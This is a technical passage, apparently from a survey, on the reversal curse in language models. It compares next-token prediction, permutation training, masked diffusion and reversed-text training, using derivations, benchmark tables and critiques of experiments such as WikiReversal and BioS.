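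$$L_{\text{any}}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{D} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right].$$

With two tokens there are only two orders, and the loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p_\theta(x_1) + \log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p_\theta(x_2) + \log p_\theta(x_1 \mid x_2)\big].$$

The last term, the prediction of x₁ from x₂, is the one that next-token prediction lacks.

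Kitouni and colleagues derive this loss from a single probability for the whole sequence. Each order gives the sequence some probability, which we can write as p_θ(x; σ), and one could take the average of these as the model's overall probability. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[p_\theta(x;\sigma)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\log p_\theta(x;\sigma)\big] = -L_{\text{any}}(x).$$

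Lowering the any-order loss therefore raises a lower bound on the log of the averaged probability. The bound equals that log only if every order gives the sequence the same probability.

Uria and colleagues point out that training on the averaged probability itself would be a different objective, with the average inside the logarithm. The difference matters for reversal. If a model has learned the forward direction of the thousand pairs perfectly but guesses evenly among the names in the backward direction, the two orders give a sentence probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million. With the average inside the logarithm, learning the backward direction would reduce the loss by only 0.7, from 7.6 to the minimum of 6.9. With the average outside, it would reduce the loss by 3.5, from 10.4 to 6.9.

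*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that the minimum loss is the same for every order. The average loss can therefore reach that minimum only if the model is optimal in every order. Even such a model might fail on a backward question, because the question is a new sentence.

Real networks do not reach the minimum. Uria and colleagues trained a network on all orders and found that it still gave the same data different probabilities in different orders. It therefore had the factorization curse by Kitouni and colleagues' strict definition. Uria and colleagues then averaged the probabilities from 16 orders, which gave better predictions than a single order on all eight of their main datasets.

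### XLNet

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) applied the objective to a large language model under the name permutation language modeling. Each token keeps its original position in the text, and the attention mask hides the tokens that come later in the sampled order.

An ordinary left-to-right model always predicts the next position, so it needs no information about which position to fill. A model that predicts tokens in a random order does need this information. Suppose the input is "was the first woman in". One order may continue with position 1, where the answer is "Tereshkova", and another with position 7, where the answer is "space". A standard network would receive the same input in both cases and give the same prediction. XLNet solves this by computing two representations of each position. One contains the position but not its token, and the model uses it to predict that token.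 The other contains both, and the model uses it as context for later predictions.

Yang and colleagues found in early experiments that the full objective learned slowly. They therefore trained XLNet only on the last tokens of each order, the ones with the most context:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{t=c+1}^{D} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right],$$

where c is the number of tokens that serve only as input. In the largest XLNet, about one token in six was a prediction target, and the targets came in runs of one to five neighboring tokens.

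This shortcut removes many of the predictions that make the objective attractive for reversal. XLNet is trained to fill small gaps in a mostly visible text, but gets almost no practice predicting from a few scattered words. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) criticizes XLNet for permuting only a small fraction of each sequence. Kitouni and colleagues argue that the shortcut can limit what the model stores, because the training procedure has no information about which tokens belong to the same entity.

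The criticism applies less to short names, since a run of five tokens can cover a whole name. XLNet also predicts the tokens of a name one after another. Yang and colleagues give the example "New York is a city" with "New York" as the target. BERT predicts "New" and "York" separately, each from "is a city". If the sampled order puts "New" before "York", XLNet predicts "New" from "is a city" and then "York" from "New" and "is a city".

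### From random orders to random masks

Masked training can implement the same objective without following an order token by token. Kitouni and colleagues derive this version, uniform-rate masking, in two steps. At step t of an order, t − 1 tokens are visible and D − t + 1 are hidden. Instead of summing over all D steps, we can pick one step at random and multiply its loss by D. And since the order is random, each hidden token is equally likely to be the next one, so we can replace the loss on the next token with the average loss over all the hidden tokens. The result is

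$$L_{\text{any}}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{D}{D-t+1} \sum_{\tau \in \sigma(\ge t)} \log p_\theta(x_\tau \mid x_{\sigma(<t)})\right],$$

where σ(≥t) is the set of hidden positions. Uria and colleagues had derived the same weight for their network.

In the seven-word sentence "Tereshkova was the first woman in space", each prediction has a weight of 7 divided by the number of hidden words. The weight is 1 if all seven words are hidden, 7/3 if three are hidden, and 7 if only "Tereshkova" is hidden. The weights in an example always add up to 7, so examples with few hidden words count as much as examples with many.

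Kitouni and colleagues check the result with two tokens. Half the time both tokens are hidden, and each prediction has a weight of 1. Otherwise one is hidden, with a weight of 2, and it is equally likely to be either. The average is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p_\theta(x_1) + \log p_\theta(x_2)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p_\theta(x_1 \mid x_2) + \log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\big],$$

which contains the same four terms as the two-token permutation loss.

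Masked diffusion models arrive at this loss from another direction. Diffusion models learn to undo noise, and in this case the noise consists of masking. For each example, the training procedure draws a masking rate r evenly between 0 and 1, hides each token independently with probability r, and divides the loss by r:

$$L_{\text{diffusion}}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{r}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right] dr.$$

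To see that the two losses are equal, consider one particular set of h hidden tokens. In the diffusion loss, each prediction for this set has a total weight of

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{r}\, r^{h}(1-r)^{D-h}\, dr = \frac{(h-1)!\,(D-h)!}{D!}.$$

In the loss based on orders, the chance that exactly h tokens are hidden is 1/D. Given h, the chance that they are this particular set is h!(D − h)!/D!, and the weight is D/h. Multiplying the three gives the same expression. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also writes the diffusion loss as a sum over every possible mask, with these weights.

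The two versions have equal losses, but their training differs because they usually use different attention. A masked diffusion model normally has bidirectional attention, so its prediction doesn't depend on the order in which it received the visible tokens. With causal attention, the prediction does depend on that order, so there are more predictions to learn. For a seven-word sentence, a bidirectional model has to learn 448 different predictions, while a formula from Xue and colleagues gives 13,699 for a causal model.

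They suspect that these additional predictions made their causal model do worse than SEDD, a bidirectional diffusion model of similar size. On LAMBADA, a collection of story passages, the causal model had a perplexity of 49.8 in random orders and SEDD had 42.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Averaging each of the causal model's predictions over 64 orderings of the visible tokens lowered its perplexity to 44.3. This supports their explanation, but the averaging would be far too slow for everyday use.

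However, causal attention provides more training signal per pass through the network. It yields a prediction for nearly every token, while uniform-rate masking scores only the hidden tokens, which are half of all tokens on average.

### Why long names need a varying rate

BERT-style training with a fixed masking rate also trains the model to predict earlier tokens from later ones, but it may hide only part of a name, because most names consist of several tokens. If "Valentina Tereshkova" is split into "Valentina", "Ter", "esh" and "kova", and only "esh" is hidden, the model can restore it from the rest of the name without using the description. To practice the backward query, the model needs an example in which the whole name is hidden and the whole description is visible.

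Let the name have k tokens and the description m. At a fixed masking rate r, the chance of such an example is rᵏ(1 − r)ᵐ. If r varies evenly between 0 and 1, the chance is

$$\int_0^1 r^{k}(1-r)^{m}\,dr = \frac{k!\,m!}{(k+m+1)!}.$$

The percentages below are arithmetic from these two formulas, not measurements.

| Masking rate | Two-token name, two-token description | Four-token name, two-token description |
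|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15% | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| Fixed at 40% | 5.8% | 0.92% |
| Fixed at 85% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Uniform | 3.3% | 0.95% |

If the name has four tokens instead of two, these examples become over 40 times rarer at BERT's rate of 15%, falling to about one in 2,700. Under the uniform rate, they become 3.5 times rarer, falling to one in 105. Kitouni and colleagues write that a fixed-rate model never gets this training signal if the name is longer than the number of tokens that training hides. That is true if training hides a set number of tokens in each example, but if it hides each token independently, the signal is very rare rather than absent.

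A fixed rate of 40% would do about as well as the uniform rate on this count, and 85% would do slightly better. But a rate that suits long names works badly for long descriptions. At 85%, an eight-token description would stay fully visible in about one example in four million. Names and descriptions vary in length, so no single fixed rate works well for all of them.

Kitouni and colleagues also argue that fixed-rate models are poor at generating text. To produce a four-token name, a model starts with four blanks and fills them one at a time, so the share of hidden tokens changes with each step. A model trained at one rate gets little training at the others. Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck tested this in *Enabling Autoregressive Models to Fill In Masked Tokens* (2025) with ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style model trained at a fixed rate of 30%. Its perplexity on hidden tokens was 2.9 when 10%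 of the text was hidden and 1,468 when 90% was hidden.

Missing context can't explain the whole increase. Israel and colleagues scored the hidden tokens from left to right and revealed each correct token before moving on, so ModernBERT always had the full text to the left. A left-to-right model with only that context had a perplexity of about 22 at every masking rate. Training at a fixed masking rate may not be the main cause either. SMDM, a masked diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained on all masking rates but did almost as badly when 90% of the tokens were hidden, with an estimated upper bound of 1,391 on its perplexity.

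For their own model, Israel and colleagues drew rates from a bell-shaped distribution centered on 50%, citing earlier work that found it more effective than a uniform rate. By the same arithmetic, their distribution would produce the useful examples for a four-token name 1.25% of the time, compared with 0.95% for the uniform rate.

### Late backward recall

Uniform-rate masking trains both directions, but models don't learn them equally fast. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 10,000 invented people, then asked it for birth dates given names and names given birth dates. Forward accuracy soon leveled off, but backward accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps. On questions drawn from Wikipedia passages, accuracy in both directions was still rising after 300,000 steps. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that backward recall may come late because training rarely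 presents the right combination of visible and hidden tokens.

The masking arithmetic shows how rare these combinations are, and also reveals a problem with this explanation. In permutation training, both tokens of the description come before all four tokens of the name in one order out of 15. The rate for masked examples is lower, at one in 105, because a masked example captures only one stage between fully hidden and fully visible, while an order passes through every stage. The average contribution to the loss is the same, since the masked example scores all four name tokens at once and gives them larger weights. In contrast, left-to-right training has the model predict the description from the name in every example where the name comes first.

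But the formulas don't change if the name and the description swap roles. Under a uniform rate, an example with the whole name visible and the whole description hidden is just as rare as the reverse. So rarity can explain why any-order training is slower than left-to-right training, but it can't by itself explain why backward recall comes later than forward recall. Backward recall may come later because a name with one token missing often still identifies the person, whereas a birth date without the day may fit several people. More of the random masks would then be useful in the forward direction.

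Kitouni and colleagues propose two ways to speed up learning. Training could start with next-token prediction and gradually move to harder combinations, or it could select the examples the model still has the most to learn from.

### Slower learning from ordinary text

To compare prediction orders without changing the attention mask, Xue and colleagues trained two models with causal attention on a large collection of web pages. Each was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters. One predicted text from left to right, and the other, which they call Any-Order GPT, predicted it in random orders. The any-order model's loss fell much more slowly early in training. A perfect model would have the same loss in every order, so the gap reflects how hard the orders are to learn rather than how much there is to learn.

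The slow start could come from having to learn so many orders with one set of weights, or from many of the orders being hard in themselves. To test this, Xue and colleagues trained other models on a single order each. Left-to-right training was much faster than training in a fixed random order. Training on blocks of four tokens, with the blocks taken from left to right but the tokens scrambled within each block, fell between the two in speed. The number of orders can't be the only problem, because even one random order is slow to learn. Neighboring words are probably the best clues to a missing word, and in a random order they are often still hidden. Luo and colleagues' models trained on scrambled text had the same difficulty.

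Mixing in some left-to-right training recovered much of the lost performance. When Xue and colleagues used left-to-right order for 10% of the training sequences and random orders for the rest, the model learned faster and reached a much lower left-to-right loss. Its loss in random orders also improved, even though it had trained on fewer randomly ordered sequences. They suggest that left-to-right order helps the model learn basic features of language, which it can then use in any order.

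In a later test of different proportions, increasing the share of left-to-right training kept improving the left-to-right loss but made the any-order loss worse. A 10% share would only slightly reduce the training that helps with reversal. With a four-token name and a two-token description, the name would follow the whole description in 6% of training sequences instead of 6.7%.

Xue and colleagues also compare their improved model with σ-GPT, an earlier any-order model, at about 350 million parameters. On LAMBADA, the improved model had a left-to-right perplexity of 42.4, compared with 61.1 for σ-GPT and 35.7 for GPT-2. They present this as evidence for the 10% mixture, but the improved model also had a better way of indicating the target position and used a running average of its weights, so the separate loss curves are better evidence. None of their tests measured recall of facts, and they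 trained no model larger than 350 million parameters, so the effect of the mixture on backward queries is unknown.

Any-order models can also require more computation to generate text. A causal model can store its computations for earlier tokens and reuse them, but in a bidirectional model each new token changes the representations of all the others. Xue and colleagues' causal model generated text about 25 times as fast as SEDD. Its text was worse than SEDD's with ordinary random sampling, but comparable when sampling from both models favored the most probable tokens.

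### Predictions that are hard in themselves

Masked training on a 20-token sentence covers more than 10 million different predictions. Kim and colleagues show that some of these predictions may be impossible to learn efficiently, even for very simple data.

A text might list randomly chosen colors for a set of objects and then state, for each pair of objects, whether their colors differ. Predicting it from left to right is easy, because the colors are random and the statements follow from them. But masked training may hide the colors and some of the statements, so that the model has to infer the colors from the remaining statements. In this well-studied type of puzzle, very few statements don't provide enough information to recover the colors, and many statements make the puzzle easy. In between, there may be enough information but no efficient way to use it.

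Kim and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a family of such texts. Over a range of masking rates, a substantial fraction of masks create problems that no efficient algorithm can solve, even if it knows exactly how the text was generated. The proof relies on a conjecture from statistical physics.

Recalling a name from a description isn't hard in this way, but the result still matters for reversal. Training averages over all masks, so some of it goes to hopeless predictions as well as useful ones. On real text, the difference between orders appears to be small. Kim and colleagues report that a masked diffusion model had a validation loss of 3.171 when predicting from left to right, 3.212 in orders close to that, and 3.245 in random orders. Perplexity was therefore about 8% higher in random orders than from left to right.

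When the model generates text, it can avoid some of the hard predictions by choosing which blank to fill next. On Sudoku puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' models from below 7% to about 90% without further training. It helps less with a backward query, because the model still has to recall the name from the description, whichever part of the name it chooses to fill in first.

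### Repeated data

The additional computation may be worthwhile when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared left-to-right and masked diffusion models that trained repeatedly on a limited dataset. The left-to-right models did better at first, including near the most compute-efficient balance of model size and data. With more passes over the same data, they began to overfit, improving on the training text but not on new text. The diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them, possibly because each pass hides different tokens, so the model has to make different predictions from the same sentence.

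This advantage may not come from learning many orders. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to token dropout, the random removal of tokens from the model's input. It reports that left-to-right models can match or exceed the data efficiency of diffusion models when trained with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. These methods can't replace any-order training for reversal, however, because neither trains a left-to-right model to predict A from B.

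## Does training in every order remove the failure in controlled tests?

Kitouni and colleagues tested their explanation by training models on the same facts with different objectives. If left-to-right models fail on backward queries because their loss has no term for predicting A from B, then models trained to predict in every order should succeed. They compared the objectives on made-up keys and values, relations between three entities, synthetic biographies and passages from Wikipedia.

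The main training objectives were next-token prediction, fixed-rate masking and uniform-rate masking, with permutation training as a second any-order objective. Every model, including those trained with masking, generated its answers from left to right, so generation order can't explain a difference in accuracy.

The type of network could explain a difference in results between training objectives, because it changed along with the objective. Kitouni and colleagues used GPT-2 for next-token prediction, BERT for fixed-rate masking, and an encoder-decoder for uniform-rate masking. In an encoder-decoder, one stack of layers processes the visible tokens and a second uses the result to make predictions. They report in a footnote that running all the objectives on the encoder-decoder gave "consistent results", but they give no numbers. Even those runs don't separate the effect of the objective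 from that of the attention mask, because the encoder-decoder used causal attention for next-token prediction but not for masked training.

### Keys and values

The simplest test is adapted from a task in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). The training data consist of pairs such as "t₀t₁ : t₂t₃", with the key before the colon and the value after it. Each key and each value has its own set of tokens, so token frequencies don't help the models answer. A forward query gives a key and requires its value, and a backward query does the reverse. Kitouni and colleagues trained the models on all the pairs and some of the queries, then tested them on the remaining queries.

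The left-to-right model scored 100% forward and 0% backward, and adding token-by-token reversed sequences to its training data didn't help. Uniform-rate masking and permutation training each scored 100% in both directions.

The left-to-right model scored zero on backward queries about new pairs even though its training data included many backward queries about other pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed similarly on biographies. Long entities weren't the reason, since the left-to-right model still did poorly in the backward direction in a variant with only two tokens, while uniform-rate masking reached 100% in both directions. Each model took a little over nine hours to train on the retrieval task with the same eight processors, so the masked model didn't need longer training.

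Fixed-rate masking produced no reversal curse, but accuracy was poor in both directions. At BERT's rate of 15%, it was 21% forward and 22% backward. Kitouni and colleagues blame the fixed rate, partly because it rarely hides a whole entity, but that rarity can't fully explain the poor accuracy here. For two-token keys and values, a rate of 40% hides the whole key while showing the whole value more often than the uniform rate does, yet a model trained at 40% scored only 17% forward and 16% backward.

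The exact size of this failure is unclear because Kitouni and colleagues label the same 15% figures as exact-match accuracy in one table and as per-token accuracy in another. The label makes no difference for scores of 0% and 100%.

### Relations between three entities

A model could pass the key-value test just by learning that a key and a value belong together and answering with whichever one the query leaves out. On real text, this shortcut would cause mistakes whenever a relation isn't symmetric.

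To detect the shortcut, Kitouni and colleagues added a third entity, so that each fact has the form A ⇒ B ⇒ C. If the arrow means "is the parent of", B's child is C and B's parent is A. The forward query "B ⇒ ?" should produce C, and the backward query "B ⇐ ?" should produce A. A model that has only learned which entities belong together has no way to choose between A and C for either query, so it should be right about half the time and otherwise give the entity on the wrong side.

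A left-to-right model trained on entity-reversed sequences, with nothing to mark them as reversed, behaved almost exactly as if every relation were symmetric. It scored 54% forward and 53% backward, and gave wrong-side answers in 44% of cases. The model trained with uniform-rate masking and the permutation model both scored 100% in each direction and never gave a wrong-side answer, so any-order training didn't succeed by treating every relation as symmetric.

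Scores for fixed-rate masking on this task varied widely with the masking rate. It scored 24% forward and 19% backward at a rate of 15%, 77% and 35% at a rate of 40%, and 2% and 1% at a rate of 85%. Wrong-side answers made up at most 1% of cases at any of these rates, so they don't explain the low scores.

### Names from birth dates

The next test used BioS, the set of 10,000 invented biographies, with forward queries for birth dates and backward queries for full names. The left-to-right model again scored 100% forward and 0% backward. Uniform-rate masking scored 100% forward and 68% backward, and permutation training scored 100% and 72%. Masking at a fixed rate never scored above 8% in either direction.

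Backward accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so 68% is probably not the ceiling. But 100% may be out of reach for any model, because the birth dates are drawn at random and, unlike the names, may repeat.

The similar results for the two any-order objectives suggest that averaging over orders matters more than the details of masking.

### Facts from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Kitouni and colleagues built the WikiReversal dataset from GenWiki, a collection of 1.3 million Wikipedia passages with annotated entities and relations. They kept only facts in which A appears before B in the passage and whose relation has at least 500 examples. They used templates to write a forward and a backward question for each fact. For example, one passage describes Agostino Magliani, an Italian financier from Laurino. The forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the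 backward question is "Who was born in Laurino?" The dataset has 42,479 facts and 31 relations, the most common of which is birthplace.

Some of WikiReversal's backward questions are unfair because they accept only one of several correct answers. Kitouni and colleagues removed questions with more than one answer in the dataset, but they didn't check for answers outside it. One question asks who was born in Laurino and accepts only Magliani, although other people were surely born there. Another asks who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah and accepts only Mohammad Ali Araki, although many clerics have held it. This is less of a problem for models trained from scratch on WikiReversal, since they have no other source of facts, but a pretrained model could be marked wrong for a true answer.

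Kitouni and colleagues trained three models of about 108 million parameters from scratch for 1,500 passes through the data. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained left-to-right model with about 7 billion parameters, for 200 passes. The training data included every passage and 80% of the questions in each direction, and they tested the models on the other 20%.

They divided the questions in two ways. In the main version, they held out the same facts in both directions, so the models had to answer from the passages. In the other version, they chose the held-out questions separately for each direction, so a model could train on the forward question about Magliani and be tested on the backward question about Laurino. The table gives accuracy in percent.

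| Model | Same facts held out: forward | Same facts held out: backward | Separate choice: forward | Separate choice: backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 14 | 4.3 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Fixed-rate masking (15%) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 29 | 10 |
| Uniform-rate masking | 11 | 7.9 | 66 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 21 | 5.2 | 20 | 9.0 |

In the main version, any-order training helped much less than it did on synthetic data. Uniform-rate masking raised backward accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9%. This gain is small, but with around 8,500 test questions in each direction, it is unlikely to be due to the choice of held-out questions. The gap between the two directions shrank from 9.7 points to 3.1, and almost half of that reduction came from worse forward accuracy. Kitouni and colleagues say in an appendix that the result isn't strong enough to count as a success. They suspect that the task needs larger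 models.

Kitouni and colleagues point out that their small masked model beat Mistral, a model about 70 times its size, on backward questions. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Mistral was almost twice as accurate on forward questions, and its pretraining makes the ambiguous questions harder for it. They also fine-tuned only about 109 million weights added to Mistral and left its original weights fixed.

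Mistral's backward accuracy was already around 5% when fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning on passages with A first added almost nothing in the backward direction, as the explanation predicts. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the initial 5% came from Mistral's pretraining data, where some of the facts appeared in the opposite order.

Some questions may also be easy to guess. About 12% of the facts link a person to a birth name, and a backward question that quotes the birth name may contain most of the answer. This could help explain how the left-to-right model got 4.3% without any pretraining.

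### Why short questions helped

When Kitouni and colleagues chose the held-out questions separately, the model trained with uniform-rate masking scored 46% on backward questions, while the left-to-right model scored 6.2%. This version is closer to Berglund and colleagues' experiment than the main version is, because most of the test facts also appear in training as a short statement in the forward order. Any-order training therefore still helps with real facts, but its advantage shrinks when the model has to learn them from a longer passage.

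Kitouni and colleagues attribute the improvement to bidirectional models' ability to learn from the questions as well as the passages. This doesn't explain why a short question is so much more useful than a passage containing the same fact. Passages may be less useful because they contain other clues. If training hides Magliani's name but leaves the town name "Laurino" visible, his birth and death dates may be visible too, and the model can use those to predict his name, whereas the test question gives only the town.

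A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the name has four tokens, the town has two, and the passage contains ten more tokens that help to identify the man. Under uniform-rate masking, the name is fully hidden and the town fully visible in one example out of 105. The ten other tokens are also hidden in one example out of 2,040. In 1,500 passes over the passage, the model would see on average less than one example in which it has to rely on the town. With a question and answer that lacked those clues, it would see about 14. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results on BioS, where the biographies also contain several attributes and backward recall came late.

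Prediction order doesn't explain every change in the table. The left-to-right model's forward accuracy rose from 14% to 28% when its training data included backward questions about the test facts. Those questions give the town before the name, so by Kitouni and colleagues' argument they shouldn't help the model predict the town from the name. Perhaps they helped by showing which words in the passage make up the expected answer.

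### Finding a path

Kitouni and colleagues argue that prediction order also matters for planning. They use the star-graph task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, as evidence. The prompt lists the links of a graph in shuffled order, followed by a start node and a goal. Several paths lead out from the start, and the model must write the one that reaches the goal. If the links are 2–6, 6–7, 5–1, 4–3, 4–2 and 3–5, the path from 4 to 7 is 4, 2, 6, 7.

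Only the first step requires a choice, between 2 and 3. After that, each node has a single link leading onward, and during training the model always receives the correct earlier nodes. It can therefore predict most of the path by looking up the next link, without learning to choose the right branch. Working backward from the goal avoids the choice, and masked training includes examples with later nodes visible and earlier ones hidden. The left-to-right model scored 50%, the same as guessing between two branches, and the model trained with uniform-rate masking scored 100%.

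This task does not test the reversal curse, because the whole graph is in the prompt and the model recalls nothing from its weights. Later work has reproduced the result but also shown other ways to solve the task. With five branches, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that left-to-right models reached about 20% accuracy, again equal to guessing, while masked diffusion models reached nearly 100%, although training was unstable. *Insertion Language Models* (Patel, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) found that masked diffusion models struggled too in harder versions where the branches could differ in length.

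*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to the next-token objective, but notes that transformers can learn the task if a simple change to the objective makes them predict several tokens. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model with an extra loss for the order of upcoming tokens solved graphs with five branches perfectly. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty to the shuffling of the links in the prompt. The star-graph results are therefore good evidence that next-token prediction can miss a simple solution, but weaker evidence that a model needs to train in every order to find it.

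### Later tests of reversal

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token prediction with two kinds of masked training on four reversal benchmarks. The training data contained many facts in both orders, to show that the relations were reversible, but it contained the test facts only with A first. Next-token models scored close to zero on the backward queries. The table shows the backward accuracy of the masked models on three of the benchmarks.

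| Benchmark | Masked model with bidirectional attention | Causal model with masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% |
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |

In the tests with celebrities and nonsense words, the bidirectional model was a pretrained BERT with 340 million parameters, and the causal model was Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. To train Gemma, Coda-Forno and colleagues put a masked copy of each sentence before the complete sentence and had the model predict the complete one.

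These results confirm that training a model to predict A from B helps on tasks that Kitouni and colleagues did not design. They also cast doubt on the claim that a fixed masking rate can't work, since BERT succeeded on the celebrities and nonsense words with a fixed rate of 15%. Gemma did worse with rates that varied between 5% and 95%, but the two models differ in too many ways to show that a fixed rate is better. BERT may have succeeded because it was already pretrained, whereas Kitouni and colleagues trained their masked models from scratch. Its 100,000 training steps may also have helped, because they gave even rare combinations of hidden and visible tokens many chances to occur.

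In all of these reversal tests, the training data contained some facts or queries in the backward order. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models without any backward examples. Each training sequence was 10 to 40 tokens long and contained a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner somewhere after it, and zeros everywhere else. A three-token version would be "0dD". In the test, the uppercase letter came first and the model had to supply the lowercase one.

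The left-to-right model scored at least 99.8% in the forward order and 0% in the reversed order at every length. The masked diffusion model scored 97% to 99% forward and 34% to 56% reversed. So a masked model can transfer some of what it learns to sentences with the entities in the opposite order, even without training on any such sentences.

How well training transfers to the reversed order depends on the network as well as the objective. For sequences of ten tokens, Jeon and colleagues compared three ways of representing token positions and found accuracies of 11.5%, 43.1% and 99.8% in the reversed order. All three models had the same training objective and kind of data, and all scored at least 98% in the forward order.

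## Does reordering the training text work as well?

Kitouni and colleagues' any-order experiments changed both the attention mask and the objective, so they can't show which change removed the failure. Reordering the training text avoids this problem because it leaves the model's causal attention and next-token loss unchanged. When some of the text has B before A, the model is trained to predict A from B, so it should be able to answer backward queries if prediction order causes the curse.

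Reordered copies also add training text, but extra text in the original order doesn't help. Berglund and colleagues trained on 30 paraphrases of each fact, and backward accuracy stayed near zero. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) notes that paraphrasing doesn't fix the reversal curse, but reversing part or all of the sentence can.

### Order or wording?

"A's father is B" and "B's child is A" differ in the order of the names and in the word for the relation. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested these two differences separately in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*. They trained four copies of Llama-7B on 1,513 real pairs of celebrities and parents. Each copy's training sentences put either the child or the parent first, and described the relation with either "child" or "father"/"mother".

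The model trained on "A's father is B" correctly answered at least 92% of the questions that named the child, even when they used the word "child", but fewer than 10% of those that named the parent. The other three models also stayed below 10% on backward questions, whatever the wording. The relation word mattered mainly when it left out information. For example, a model trained on "A is B's child" scored only 63% to 79% when asked for A's father or mother, probably because the sentence doesn't say which one B is.

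Guo and colleagues also tried prompts with worked examples that restated the training fact before answering. Backward accuracy stayed low, which isn't surprising. To restate the fact before answering "Who is B's child?", the model has to begin with "A's father is B", so it has to produce the answer, A, first.

### Four ways to reverse a sentence

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. They tried four kinds of reversal, which would change "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" as follows.

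| Reversal | Result |
|---|---|
| Token | space in woman first the was kova esh Ter Valentina |
| Word | space in woman first the was Tereshkova Valentina |
| Entity-preserving | space in woman first the was Valentina Tereshkova |
| Random-segment (one possible result) | woman in space / the first / Valentina Tereshkova was |

Entity-preserving reversal needs a program that finds the names. Random-segment reversal avoids this by cutting the text into chunks of random length, up to k tokens, with a special marker between them. The cuts change each time the model trains on the text. With all four kinds of reversal, the model still predicts each token from the ones before it. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language, and hope the model can use facts learned in one language when it writes in the other.

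### Names that come out backward

The simplest test used 10,000 pairs of entities with names made of code words. The training data contained every forward statement and half of the backward ones, and the remaining backward statements were the test set. The table shows backward accuracy in percent by name length.

| Training text | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
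| With word reversal | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| With entity-preserving reversal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With random segments of up to 2 words | 100 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| With random segments of up to 5 words | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Word reversal fails on longer names because the model learns to write them backward. In the Tereshkova example, it learns to predict "Tereshkova" from the description, then "Valentina" from the description and "Tereshkova". But the answer to a question has to start with "Valentina". If the name consists of the words n₁ and n₂, the probability that the model needs is

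$$p(n_1 \mid B) = \sum_{n_2} p(n_2 \mid B)\,p(n_1 \mid n_2, B).$$

Training on reversed text teaches the model to predict a person's last name from a description, and the first name from the last name and the description. To write the name in its usual order, the model needs the probability of the first name given only the description. It could get this by multiplying the two probabilities it has learned for each possible last name and adding the results, but nothing makes the network do that calculation. This is another case of the factorization curse, in which a model trained to predict tokens in one order fails to predict them in another, and here the tokens are the parts of a name.

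A test on biographies shows this more clearly. Golovneva and colleagues used Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which begin with the person's name, and asked the model for either the full name or only the last name. The table gives percent accuracy when the question listed all six attributes.

| Training text | Full name | Last name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| With token reversal | 0.0 | 63.7 |
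| With word reversal | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| With entity-preserving reversal | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| With random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.8 | 1.1 |

After word reversal, the model almost always gets the last name right but never the full name. It has learned who the person is, but it can only produce the name starting from the end. After entity-preserving reversal, the model can write the full name but can't give the last name alone, because it has learned to predict the last name only after the first name.

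None of these methods could recover a name from a birth date alone. Reversing a biography moves the name to the end, so the model learns to predict it from all the attributes together. With entity-preserving reversal, accuracy was 99.0% given six attributes, 87.8% given three, and zero given only the birth date. Uniform-rate masking reached 68% from the birth date on Kitouni and colleagues' smaller set of biographies, probably because it trains the model on many combinations of clues.

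Kitouni and colleagues found the same contrast with their keys and values. Token reversal left backward accuracy at 0%, while entity-preserving reversal solved the task. They argue that a question about a multi-token entity requires text "reversed in chunks" rather than token by token. They say that token reversal can work when the answer is a single token.

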